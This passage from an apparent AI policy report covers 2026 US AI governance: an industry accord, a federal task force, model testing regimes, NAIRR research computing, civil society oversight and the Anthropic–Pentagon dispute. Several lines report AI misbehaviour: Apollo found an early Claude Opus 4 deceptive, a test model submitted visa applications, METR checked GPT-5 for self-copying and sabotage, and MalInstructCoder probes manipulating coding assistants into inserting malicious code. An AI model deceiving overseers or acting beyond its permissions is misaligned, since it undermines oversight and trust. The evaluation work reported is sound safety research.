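- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, also notes that the accord has no penalties or timetable. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, so a company can stay out of the accord and still let the government test its models.

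Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, outsiders may be able to check whether a company has set up a board committee, but not whether its controls work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

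Five days later, the president announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor of OPM and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says they report to the president and his chief of staff and will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies.

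On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

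Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But they discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, so it is unclear what would count as late or what they could do about it. Michael's role is also awkward, because he helps to choose the Pentagon's AI suppliers and spent much of 2026 moving its classified work away from Anthropic. A company might hesitate to report an embarrassing failure to an official who could use it as a reason to buy from someone else.

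### Would compulsory testing work better?

When testing is voluntary, testers depend on the companies they test. A company can offer a model late, restrict what testers see, or stop cooperating after a harsh report. CAISI and AISI need to stay on good terms with a handful of developers, which gives them a reason to be tactful. Independent non-profit evaluators face much the same problem. The dispute over the June order also suggests that a few executives can delay even a voluntary scheme.

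The government also has leverage, partly as a large customer. About a week after the order, it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls the episode chaotic. Mondaq suggests that developers may feel obliged to join the voluntary framework because refusing could invite national security scrutiny. This pressure makes testers less dependent on companies' goodwill, but it is a poor substitute for a law because companies can't predict when officials will use it.

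Defenders of voluntary testing reply that companies would cooperate less if the government compelled them to take part. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make engineers explain where they think the weak points are. The tests of ChatGPT Agent worked well because OpenAI shared prototypes and fixed problems quickly. Under a licensing system, its lawyers might have told staff to answer only the questions they were asked. AISI would find it especially hard to compel companies, because the developers whose models it most wants to test are American.

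This is a good argument against making everything compulsory, but a government can require some things and leave others voluntary. US airlines must report accidents to federal investigators. Pilots can also report near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and aviation regulators generally don't use those reports against them. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models sold in Europe to evaluate those models and report serious incidents, so there should eventually be evidence on whether such duties make companies less cooperative.

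For AI, Congress could require developers to give notice of new frontier models, allow basic tests before release and report serious incidents by a fixed deadline. More detailed work could stay voluntary. That work, and the confidential reports of near misses, should go to a body that neither punishes companies nor buys from them, which makes CAISI a better fit than the Pentagon.

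## Universities and shared research computing

Universities can offer a government trained people, openly published research, and work on problems that no company expects to profit from soon, but they can't sell it a frontier model.

Geoffrey Hinton studied neural networks for decades while most of industry ignored them. In 2012 he and two students at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network on two graphics cards made for video games, and it won a major competition by a wide margin. Google bought their start-up a few months later.

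Companies still rely on universities for staff. Every year more than 2,000 students do research in centres that the National Science Foundation (NSF) supports jointly with industry, and member companies hire about 30% of them, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

Openness matters more as companies publish less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 and released it as open source for only four. Without the code, outsiders can't repeat a training run or check safety claims that depend on the details of that run.

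### How far universities have fallen behind

Industry produced 87 of those 95 models, universities produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list isn't exhaustive. Because it counts only models, it also leaves out a university's contribution when a company adopts its training method.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of new American AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Losing professors does more lasting harm than losing new graduates, because professors train the next generation. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after AI professors left for industry, students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money.

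The researchers who stay at universities have few chips. In a 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions, Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University found that two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower. Most could use between one and eight processors at a time. The sample was small, and a CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, published in 2023, found that they more often felt held back by a shortage of talented people than of compute. But frontier experiments have become far more expensive since then.

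### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the US government's main attempt to give academics more computing power. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024.

Most of the dependable capacity comes from federally supported supercomputing centres, mainly at universities. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,360 H100-generation chips at five centres, including 608 in Texas and 456 in Illinois, along with many older chips. Other federal agencies mostly contribute data and advice. NASA, for example, offers datasets and tutorials.

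Companies donate the rest. NSF lists $30 million of support from Nvidia, $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft and up to $1.25 million from OpenAI. Anthropic offered ten climate researchers access to Claude. The cloud company Voltage Park gave one million hours of computing on H100 chips, enough to run 114 chips for a year. In January 2026, however, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". Nvidia's cloud service had accounted for $24 million of its pledge.

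A researcher gets computing time in five steps:

1. The researcher sends a request of up to three pages, which explains the project and shows how much computing it needs.
2. At least two reviewers judge whether the project is feasible, ready to start and in need of NAIRR's machines. Reviews take place about once a month.
3. A committee with a member from every supplier matches the approved projects to machines, and may change the amount.
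4. The researcher hears the result within three months and spends another one to three weeks getting set up.
5. The team has 12 months to use the time, and must report on its progress and make its results openly available.

Newcomers can also ask for a trial of up to three months, which reviewers decide on within two weeks.

The companies have seats on the matching committee, which could discourage someone who wants to look for flaws in their products. Applicants can keep their proposals hidden from the companies only if they request government-funded machines and nothing else.

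The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026). Many awards were small. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer to model how proteins interact.

Demand was much larger than supply. Researchers had asked for nearly 100 million processor-hours by early 2025, according to *One Year In* by OpenMined, a non-profit that supplies privacy software to the pilot. The 1,360 newest chips would take more than eight years to provide that much. Applicants may have asked for more than they needed, but Antypas (2025) reported in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* that only about 350 projects were under way after more than 600 requests.

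### Its budget and legal position

The NAIRR pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a national operations centre with its counterpart in Texas. The money pays for coordination, a website, training and user support. It can't pay for research or new machines, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years.

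NAIRR also has no law of its own. The CREATE AI Act would establish it in statute. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a Senate version in April 2026, and a House committee approved the House bill 29 to 0 in June. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further House action by early September. The Act would make NAIRR harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to fund it every year.

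### Compared with one frontier training run

NAIRR's nominal capacity may have shrunk since its launch. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated in 2024 that the first machines together matched about 5,000 H100 chips, but 87.5% of that came from Summit, an ageing Energy Department supercomputer that was about to close. Researchers could use the machines for only part of the year. The computing time that CSET could count totalled about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or 15% of what OpenAI needed to train GPT-4.

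An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run typically achieves around 40% of that. If one project had all 1,360 newer chips to itself for a year, it could do:

1,360 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations

CSET's figures imply that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which NAIRR could perform in 15 months. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take NAIRR 29 years. Frontier training runs have grown since then.

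| Machines | Equivalent in H100 chips | A run the size of GPT-4's | A run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's newer federal chips | 1,360 | 15 months | 29 years |
| Isambard-AI (Britain) | 5,448 | 4 months | 7 years |
| Empire AI (New York) | About 800 | 2 years | 50 years |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.5 million | 10 hours | 10 days |

The table leaves out NAIRR's donated cloud time and its older chips (equivalent to a few hundred H100s). It also doesn't account for the other users of the public machines. These omissions don't change the comparison much, because Colossus 2 could do a year of NAIRR's work in about eight hours.

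### Britain and New York

Britain has put more of its public research computing in one place than the United States has. Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine at the University of Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. That is four times as many comparable chips as NAIRR has, in a country with a fifth of the population. Isambard-AI and a smaller machine in Cambridge form the core of the British AI Research Resource, which the government plans to expand twentyfold by 2030. The government also promised its safety testers at AISI priority on these machines, which they share with academic researchers.

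British funding has been erratic. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced. It revived the largest, a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, the following year.

Some US states have started their own schemes, and OpenMined's *Two Years In* cites Empire AI as a leading example. New York State set it up with public and private universities and philanthropic donors, and the University at Buffalo hosts the machines. The first machine had 96 H100 chips. The consortium then ordered 288 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each with roughly two and a half times the computing power of an H100. A handful of New York universities would therefore share more than half as much computing power as NAIRR's newer chips offer the whole country.

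Researchers in poorer states, however, get nothing from New York's machines. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs, which could spread the benefit. If all of that money went on hardware at the $35,000 per chip that Colossus cost, it would buy about 2,900 chips, twice the number of H100-class chips NAIRR has now, but the hubs will also have to pay for staff, training and electricity.

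### Whether shared computing protects a lead

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsors the CREATE AI Act in the House, argues that advanced research may otherwise happen only inside large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). NAIRR won't produce a competitor to Claude or ChatGPT, and sceptics can argue from the table that the sums are too small to matter at the frontier, but much useful research doesn't need a frontier training run.

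A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a researcher needs at least ten of them just to load the model. Sixteen would be enough to study how it works at full precision, and no frontier developer would notice the loss of that many. One NAIRR project, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, gives researchers access to the internal calculations of large models.

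A small academic team with modest computing power can also change how companies build frontier models. In 2022, before NAIRR existed, Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step in language models by moving less data in and out of a chip's main memory. Developers around the world adopted it.

FlashAttention also shows the weakness in the argument about keeping a lead, because Chinese developers could use it as soon as American ones could. Open research speeds up the whole field, and it helps one country more than another only if that country's companies apply the results sooner or hire the people who produced them. American developers also have a good deal to learn from Chinese publications, which made up 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, according to the AI Index.

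The case for shared computing is stronger if losing ground means that AI spreads slowly through the economy. According to Jeffrey Ding's theory, a country needs many people who can apply AI competently. NAIRR gave 6,000 students practice with AI in two years, but American universities award more than 100,000 computing degrees a year, so it would have to reach many more students to make much difference nationally.

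Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of NAIRR. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts users and describes promising projects, such as a model that identifies crop pests and a test of how well AI can untie knots. It doesn't show what those researchers would have done without NAIRR, and some might have found other machines or run smaller experiments. NSF could find out by comparing applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed it, and following their publications and careers for several years. NSF already has the reviewers' assessments, so the study should be fairly cheap.

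### Open research and security restrictions

President Reagan set the basic American rule on open research in 1985. Under his directive, NSDD-189, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any work it needs to control. Export law follows a similar principle. Showing controlled technology to a foreign student in an American laboratory normally counts as exporting it to the student's home country, but fundamental research that the university intends to publish is exempt.

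If a university lets a partner company or agency veto publication, the work may lose that exemption, and the university might need an export licence before some of its students can take part. A professor who wants to study a company's unreleased model may therefore have to choose between access to the model and an open laboratory.

NAIRR is mostly open. Its users must work through a US-based organisation, but only a few of its machines are restricted to American citizens. Some of the resulting research could help attackers. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to build MalInstructCoder, which tests whether someone can manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. Publishing such work warns the companies that make the assistants, but it also gives criminals methods to try.

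Some universities keep classified research separate from open research. MIT does its classified work at Lincoln Laboratory, away from the main campus, so that students can publish freely. This works for projects that are clearly secret from the start, but it helps less when an open project unexpectedly finds something dangerous. In that case, briefly delaying publication while companies fix the flaw seems better than classifying the whole field.

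Restrictions based on nationality do more harm, because non-citizens earn most American AI doctorates. The AI Index found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year alone. Security rules are unlikely to explain the whole fall, since visa costs, the job market and cuts to research funding may also have put people off.

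### Federal science cuts

The Trump administration has asked Congress to cut NSF's regular budget by 55% in fiscal year 2027, from $8.75 billion to just under $4 billion. A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion instead, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. Congress rejected most of a similar cut that the administration sought a year earlier. The stopgap funding law runs only until 11 December, so NSF's budget for the year is still unsettled.

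The administration wants to protect AI from the worst of the cuts. Its request includes $655 million for AI, about a sixth of NSF's proposed regular budget. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that total federal research funding would still fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

Protecting the AI budget doesn't fully protect AI research, which draws on mathematicians, statisticians and engineers whose grants come from other parts of NSF. The House proposal alone would cut $1.75 billion, 50 times the NAIRR operations centre's five-year award. NAIRR gives researchers computing time but doesn't pay their salaries, so a laboratory that wins 5,000 hours but loses the grant that pays its doctoral student may have nobody to use the time.

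## Civil society as adviser, evaluator and critic

Non-profits have even fewer chips than universities, and few could help an agency install a model. The White House still named civil society as a partner in NSM-25, which was meant to make American AI safe and trustworthy as well as to get agencies using it. Outside groups can help with the first goal because agencies and companies are not convincing judges of their own conduct.

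Civil society here means non-profit bodies outside government, business and universities, such as civil liberties groups, trade unions, churches, think tanks and independent testing organisations. These categories overlap. RAND is a non-profit funded mainly by the government, and the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, is based at New York University's law school.

Some civil society groups advise officials on rules, some test models independently, and some hold governments and companies to account. These roles are hard to combine because advisers need officials to listen and testers need developers to give them access to models, but critics may have to embarrass those same officials and developers.

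### Advising on rules

In 2023 NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium to help it write guidelines for measuring and testing AI. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* lists civil society organisations among the intended members, along with companies, academics and officials. The founding members that NIST (2024) announced the following February included Amazon, Anthropic, Apple and Bank of America, as well as the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. METR, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety, which study dangerous behaviour in AI models, also joined.

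In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organisations under its old name. The NIST AI Consortium, as it is now called, concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, and also promotes American AI products. Some of the safety work continues. NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security, and another group will work with the intelligence agencies' research arm on flaws that make language models unreliable for analysts.

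NIST now wants new members with relevant technical capabilities and admits them first come, first served. That suits METR, but a union or an anti-poverty charity may know more about who gets hurt than about how to write a benchmark, and could find it harder to qualify. Members also sign a CRADA, under which a federal laboratory can't pay its partner, so a charity with ten staff will feel the cost of sending someone to meetings far more than Amazon will.

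In its announcements, NIST doesn't identify any guideline that changed because of a non-profit's advice. A letter from March 2025 had a clearer result. President Trump had ordered a review of the rules for civilian agencies' use of AI, and in the letter rights groups asked the White House budget office to keep two parts of them: public inventories of what agencies use AI for, and minimum safeguards where AI affects people's rights or safety. Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge US executive branch to keep gov't agency AI inventory* describes the request. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025), which led the effort, appealed to the administration's own priorities by citing Trump's first-term orders on AI and the careful use of taxpayers' money.

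The budget office kept versions of both when it replaced the rules in April. The letter may not have been the reason, since Trump had ordered the first inventories in 2020.

### Testing models independently

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested the model for signs that it could greatly speed up AI research, copy itself beyond anyone's control or sabotage its developer. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two and a quarter hours, and judged those dangers unlikely at that level of ability.

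OpenAI gave METR unusual access. METR's staff could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR deserves credit for disclosing this condition, but readers still can't know whether OpenAI would have approved an alarming report.

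The same year, Anthropic published a harsher verdict in its own report on its model Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, a London evaluator that began as a project of a charity, had tested an early version and found that it deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic released a later version, in which it said it had largely fixed the problem.

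Non-profits also check models for political bias. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) mentions that the foundation, a right-leaning think tank in Washington, was one of three organisations that worked with Anthropic on a review of how its models handle free expression and political conversations. The newsletter gives no method or results, so it shows little more than that the foundation had access. But the review had some commercial value for Anthropic, because NSPM-11 forbids security agencies from using AI that embeds ideological bias.

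In all three cases the developer agreed to the test and controlled what the testers could see. Even a non-profit that refuses payment may be unable to work without the company's consent.

### What critics asked for in July 2024

Three months before President Biden signed NSM-25, 12 organisations, including the ACLU, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy & Technology, and three individuals sent his advisers an open letter, which the Brennan Center (2024) published. The signatories wanted the new memorandum to start from the budget office's rules on AI, which exempted national security systems (EPIC, 2024).

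The signatories argued that agencies were bringing AI into decisions about whom to watch, search at the border, keep off a flight or kill. Many of the programmes behind those decisions had never been meaningfully tested to see whether they worked. The signatories thought that the national security state should not "grade its own homework", and asked for outside oversight and public information about how agencies used AI. They also wanted the government to ban or heavily restrict some uses, including mass surveillance, predictive policing and the selection of targets.

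| Request | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or restrict the most dangerous uses | A list of banned uses, including inferring people's emotions and removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons | No list, but a general bar on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Tell the public how agencies use AI | A public framework, but no duty to publish the inventories of high-impact uses | No duty to publish an inventory or the new governance policy |
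| Outside oversight | None added, but a role for each agency's own privacy and civil liberties officials | None added, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance |
| Narrow, temporary exemptions | Annual waivers, on fairly broad grounds | Left to later policy |

The signatories got much of what they wanted on banned uses but very little on outside oversight. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, reports that an agency could seek a waiver from the minimum safeguards if those safeguards would be an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Analysts could also issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output, as long as they warned the reader.

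The ACLU complained that the policy imposed "few substantive safeguards". Patrick Toomey, of its National Security Project, said agencies "must not be left to police themselves", according to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. 'squandering' its lead*. Miller (2024) reported in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* that the Center for Democracy & Technology made the same complaint. The technology companies' main trade association praised the memorandum and asked officials to keep drawing on industry's expertise.

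Civil society critics also sometimes change what companies do. In 2025 a coalition of non-profits urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from taking its business out of its non-profit parent's control. OpenAI dropped that part of its plan in May, saying it had done so after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

### How the wording changed

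The White House named civil society as a partner several times in NSM-25, but mainly as a source of research and staff. It told agencies to pursue partnerships on AI safety research with leading institutions, including civil society, and to consider recruiting experts from non-profits. It gave outside groups no formal part in oversight. When it told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to continually consult outsiders about new AI capabilities, it mentioned technology companies, defence companies and investors.

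In NSPM-11 the White House promised to work closely with "the private sector and academia" and did not mention civil society. Non-profits lose less in practice than the change in wording suggests, because they had little formal power. Their staff can still contribute as individuals, since the planned AI reserve is open to "non-governmental" talent. But there is no longer a presidential memorandum calling civil society a partner, which makes it easier for officials to avoid talking to groups such as the ACLU.

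Four days after President Trump signed the new memorandum, EPIC complained that agencies had received no concrete instructions for protecting rights, and that the president had cancelled the NSM-25 framework without replacing it. EPIC also objected to a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". The usual term in intelligence law is "US persons", which also covers the roughly 13 million permanent residents.

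EPIC is right that the memorandum is vague. Its criticism about the framework is weaker, because the White House ordered officials to issue a new governance policy by 3 September 2026 and to keep it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules still include safeguards for high-impact uses. But outsiders may never be able to judge the new policy, because the White House did not ask for it to be public, as it wanted the NSM-25 framework to be.

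The reference to citizens doesn't remove anyone's legal rights. A presidential memorandum can't override the Constitution, which protects non-citizens too, and the White House also ordered agencies to comply with the Constitution. But a hurried official might take the narrower phrase as guidance.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the memorandum and before EPIC's criticism, calls civil liberties and constitutional protections "non-negotiable". Both sides agree that the protections exist. EPIC wants to know who will check that agencies respect them, and the White House leaves that to the agencies' own chain of command.

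In October the president said the Super Intelligence Force would reach out to public interest groups and religious organisations, the Associated Press reported. He seemed to be inviting outside groups back in. The task force's chairman is to lead a working group on the companies' accord, according to Stan.

Nobody seems to have reported by early December that officials had met public interest or religious groups, though they may have done so privately. Some religious leaders were already prepared. *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns, meet with tech leaders* (Christian, 2026) reported in September that the Catholic bishops had set up their own AI task force and were talking to technology leaders and lawmakers.

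### Access to secrets

Critics can hardly assess a programme without knowing what it does. In April 2024 the ACLU sued the NSA for records of how it uses AI, according to *ACLU Sues NSA, Defense Department for AI Spy Program Records*, a Bloomberg Law story reposted by the privacy blogger Dissent (2024).

Two earlier cases show how much such records matter. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out an ACLU challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the agency was likely to intercept their messages. Four months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked proof of a different programme, which collected Americans' phone records in bulk. The ACLU sued over that programme, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

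A civil society group that partners with the government can learn more about its AI systems but can say less about them publicly. If a tester with a security clearance found that a targeting system often mistook civilians for soldiers, the tester could tell the agency but not the public.

The July 2024 signatories proposed getting round this by strengthening the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board or creating something like it. The board is an independent government body whose members have clearances and publish what they can. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no terrorist threat to the United States in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

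Non-profits could advise the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board without seeing classified information themselves. The *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024) was a submission to the board's inquiry into AI and counterterrorism, and Bogen (2024), of the Center for Democracy & Technology, gave evidence at its public forum. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

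Some secrecy has little to do with protecting intelligence sources. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish the rules for reviewing frontier models before their release. Officials had gone through the rules with selected companies a month earlier, so businesses that stood to gain knew more about them than groups that might object.

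### Money

Much of the funding available to non-profits for work on AI comes from people who made their money in technology. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has also funded many AI safety organisations. The Center for Democracy & Technology has long received part of its budget from technology companies. EPIC says that individual supporters fund its work. METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits from them.

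Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also helps lead Public First Action, a political group to which Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026. Nothing suggests that this money shaped the September letter, and publishing the review rules would not obviously help Anthropic. Still, a competitor could reasonably ask whether Carson's organisation would criticise Anthropic as quickly as it would criticise OpenAI.

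Questions about funding can also be used against critics. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised its restructuring, demanding details of their funding. A small charity may have to spend a large part of its budget on lawyers to answer a subpoena.

Government grants would make testers independent of the companies but dependent on a government that is a large customer of those companies. A levy on developers would be better, if a neutral body collected it and chose the testers. American national banks already pay for their federal supervision through compulsory fees. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure would have raised nearly $10 million in the third quarter of 2026.

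A non-profit can be a partner on one subject and a watchdog on another, provided that it publishes its funding and the terms of its access. It can't do both on the same system if the agency or company can veto what it publishes. The government needs some groups that accept confidentiality to test models, and others that refuse confidentiality agreements.

### Whether consultation slows a government down

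Space Daily's *US unveils national security memorandum on AI* (2024) quotes a senior official who said it was "particularly imperative" to adopt AI faster to stay ahead of rivals. If the official is right, delaying adoption to listen to critics makes it harder to stay ahead.

Most of the documented delays have causes other than consultation, such as security testing and slow procurement. Consultation can also run alongside other work. Officials had 90 days to write the governance policy that NSPM-11 requires, and could have spent 30 of them taking public comments on a draft without missing the deadline.

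Leaving critics out of a programme's planning may only delay their opposition. In 2002 DARPA began a programme called Total Information Awareness, which would have searched travel, financial and other personal records for signs of terrorism. EPIC and the ACLU campaigned against it once it became widely known, and Congress cut off most of the funding in 2003. DARPA might have saved some of the work by agreeing privacy rules with critics first, although some opponents would have rejected the programme on any terms.

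The groups now outside NSPM-11 can take the same route. Fifteen organisations have written to Congress urging it to close legal loopholes that let agencies use AI for surveillance, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI*.

Critics' demands are a more serious competitive concern than the time they take to make them. A ban on letting AI select targets, for example, would give up a capability that China might keep. Hearing the case for a ban earlier wouldn't persuade officials who believe the capability will decide a war, and critics who think it will kill the wrong people would still object even if a rival had it.

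## Who decides how a company's AI may be used

Civil society groups can only ask a government to rule out a use of AI, but a company that supplies a model can write that limit into its contract. Once agencies depend on the model, they have to settle whether the supplier may restrict how they use it, and whether they may refuse any restriction that goes beyond the law. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over both questions for most of 2026.

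### The contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security users, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. Staff could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets without a person deciding.

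Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits and couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude Gov. The Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the defence department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to put similar wording into all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two of them.

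Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for limiting Claude's use in weapons and in surveillance. He thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. As models improve, the first objection should weaken, but the second gets stronger.

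### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's wording. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that the government can't do without it.

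Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

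Anthropic received the formal letter designating it a supply chain risk on 4 March. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated three days after the public announcements. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and said one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

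On the morning the letter arrived, Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and told him "we are very close here". That is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Congress assigned challenges under each to a different court. Anthropic filed a lawsuit in each court on 9 March.

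| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions maliciously or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required, but officials must consult, consider milder measures and tell Congress | Required, though an agency can delay it in an emergency |
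| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld, 2-1 (25 September) |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in August. Anthropic had shown that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a risk under section 3252, and that nothing in the statute let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She also found that he had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

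The appeals court sided with the government from early on, refusing on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

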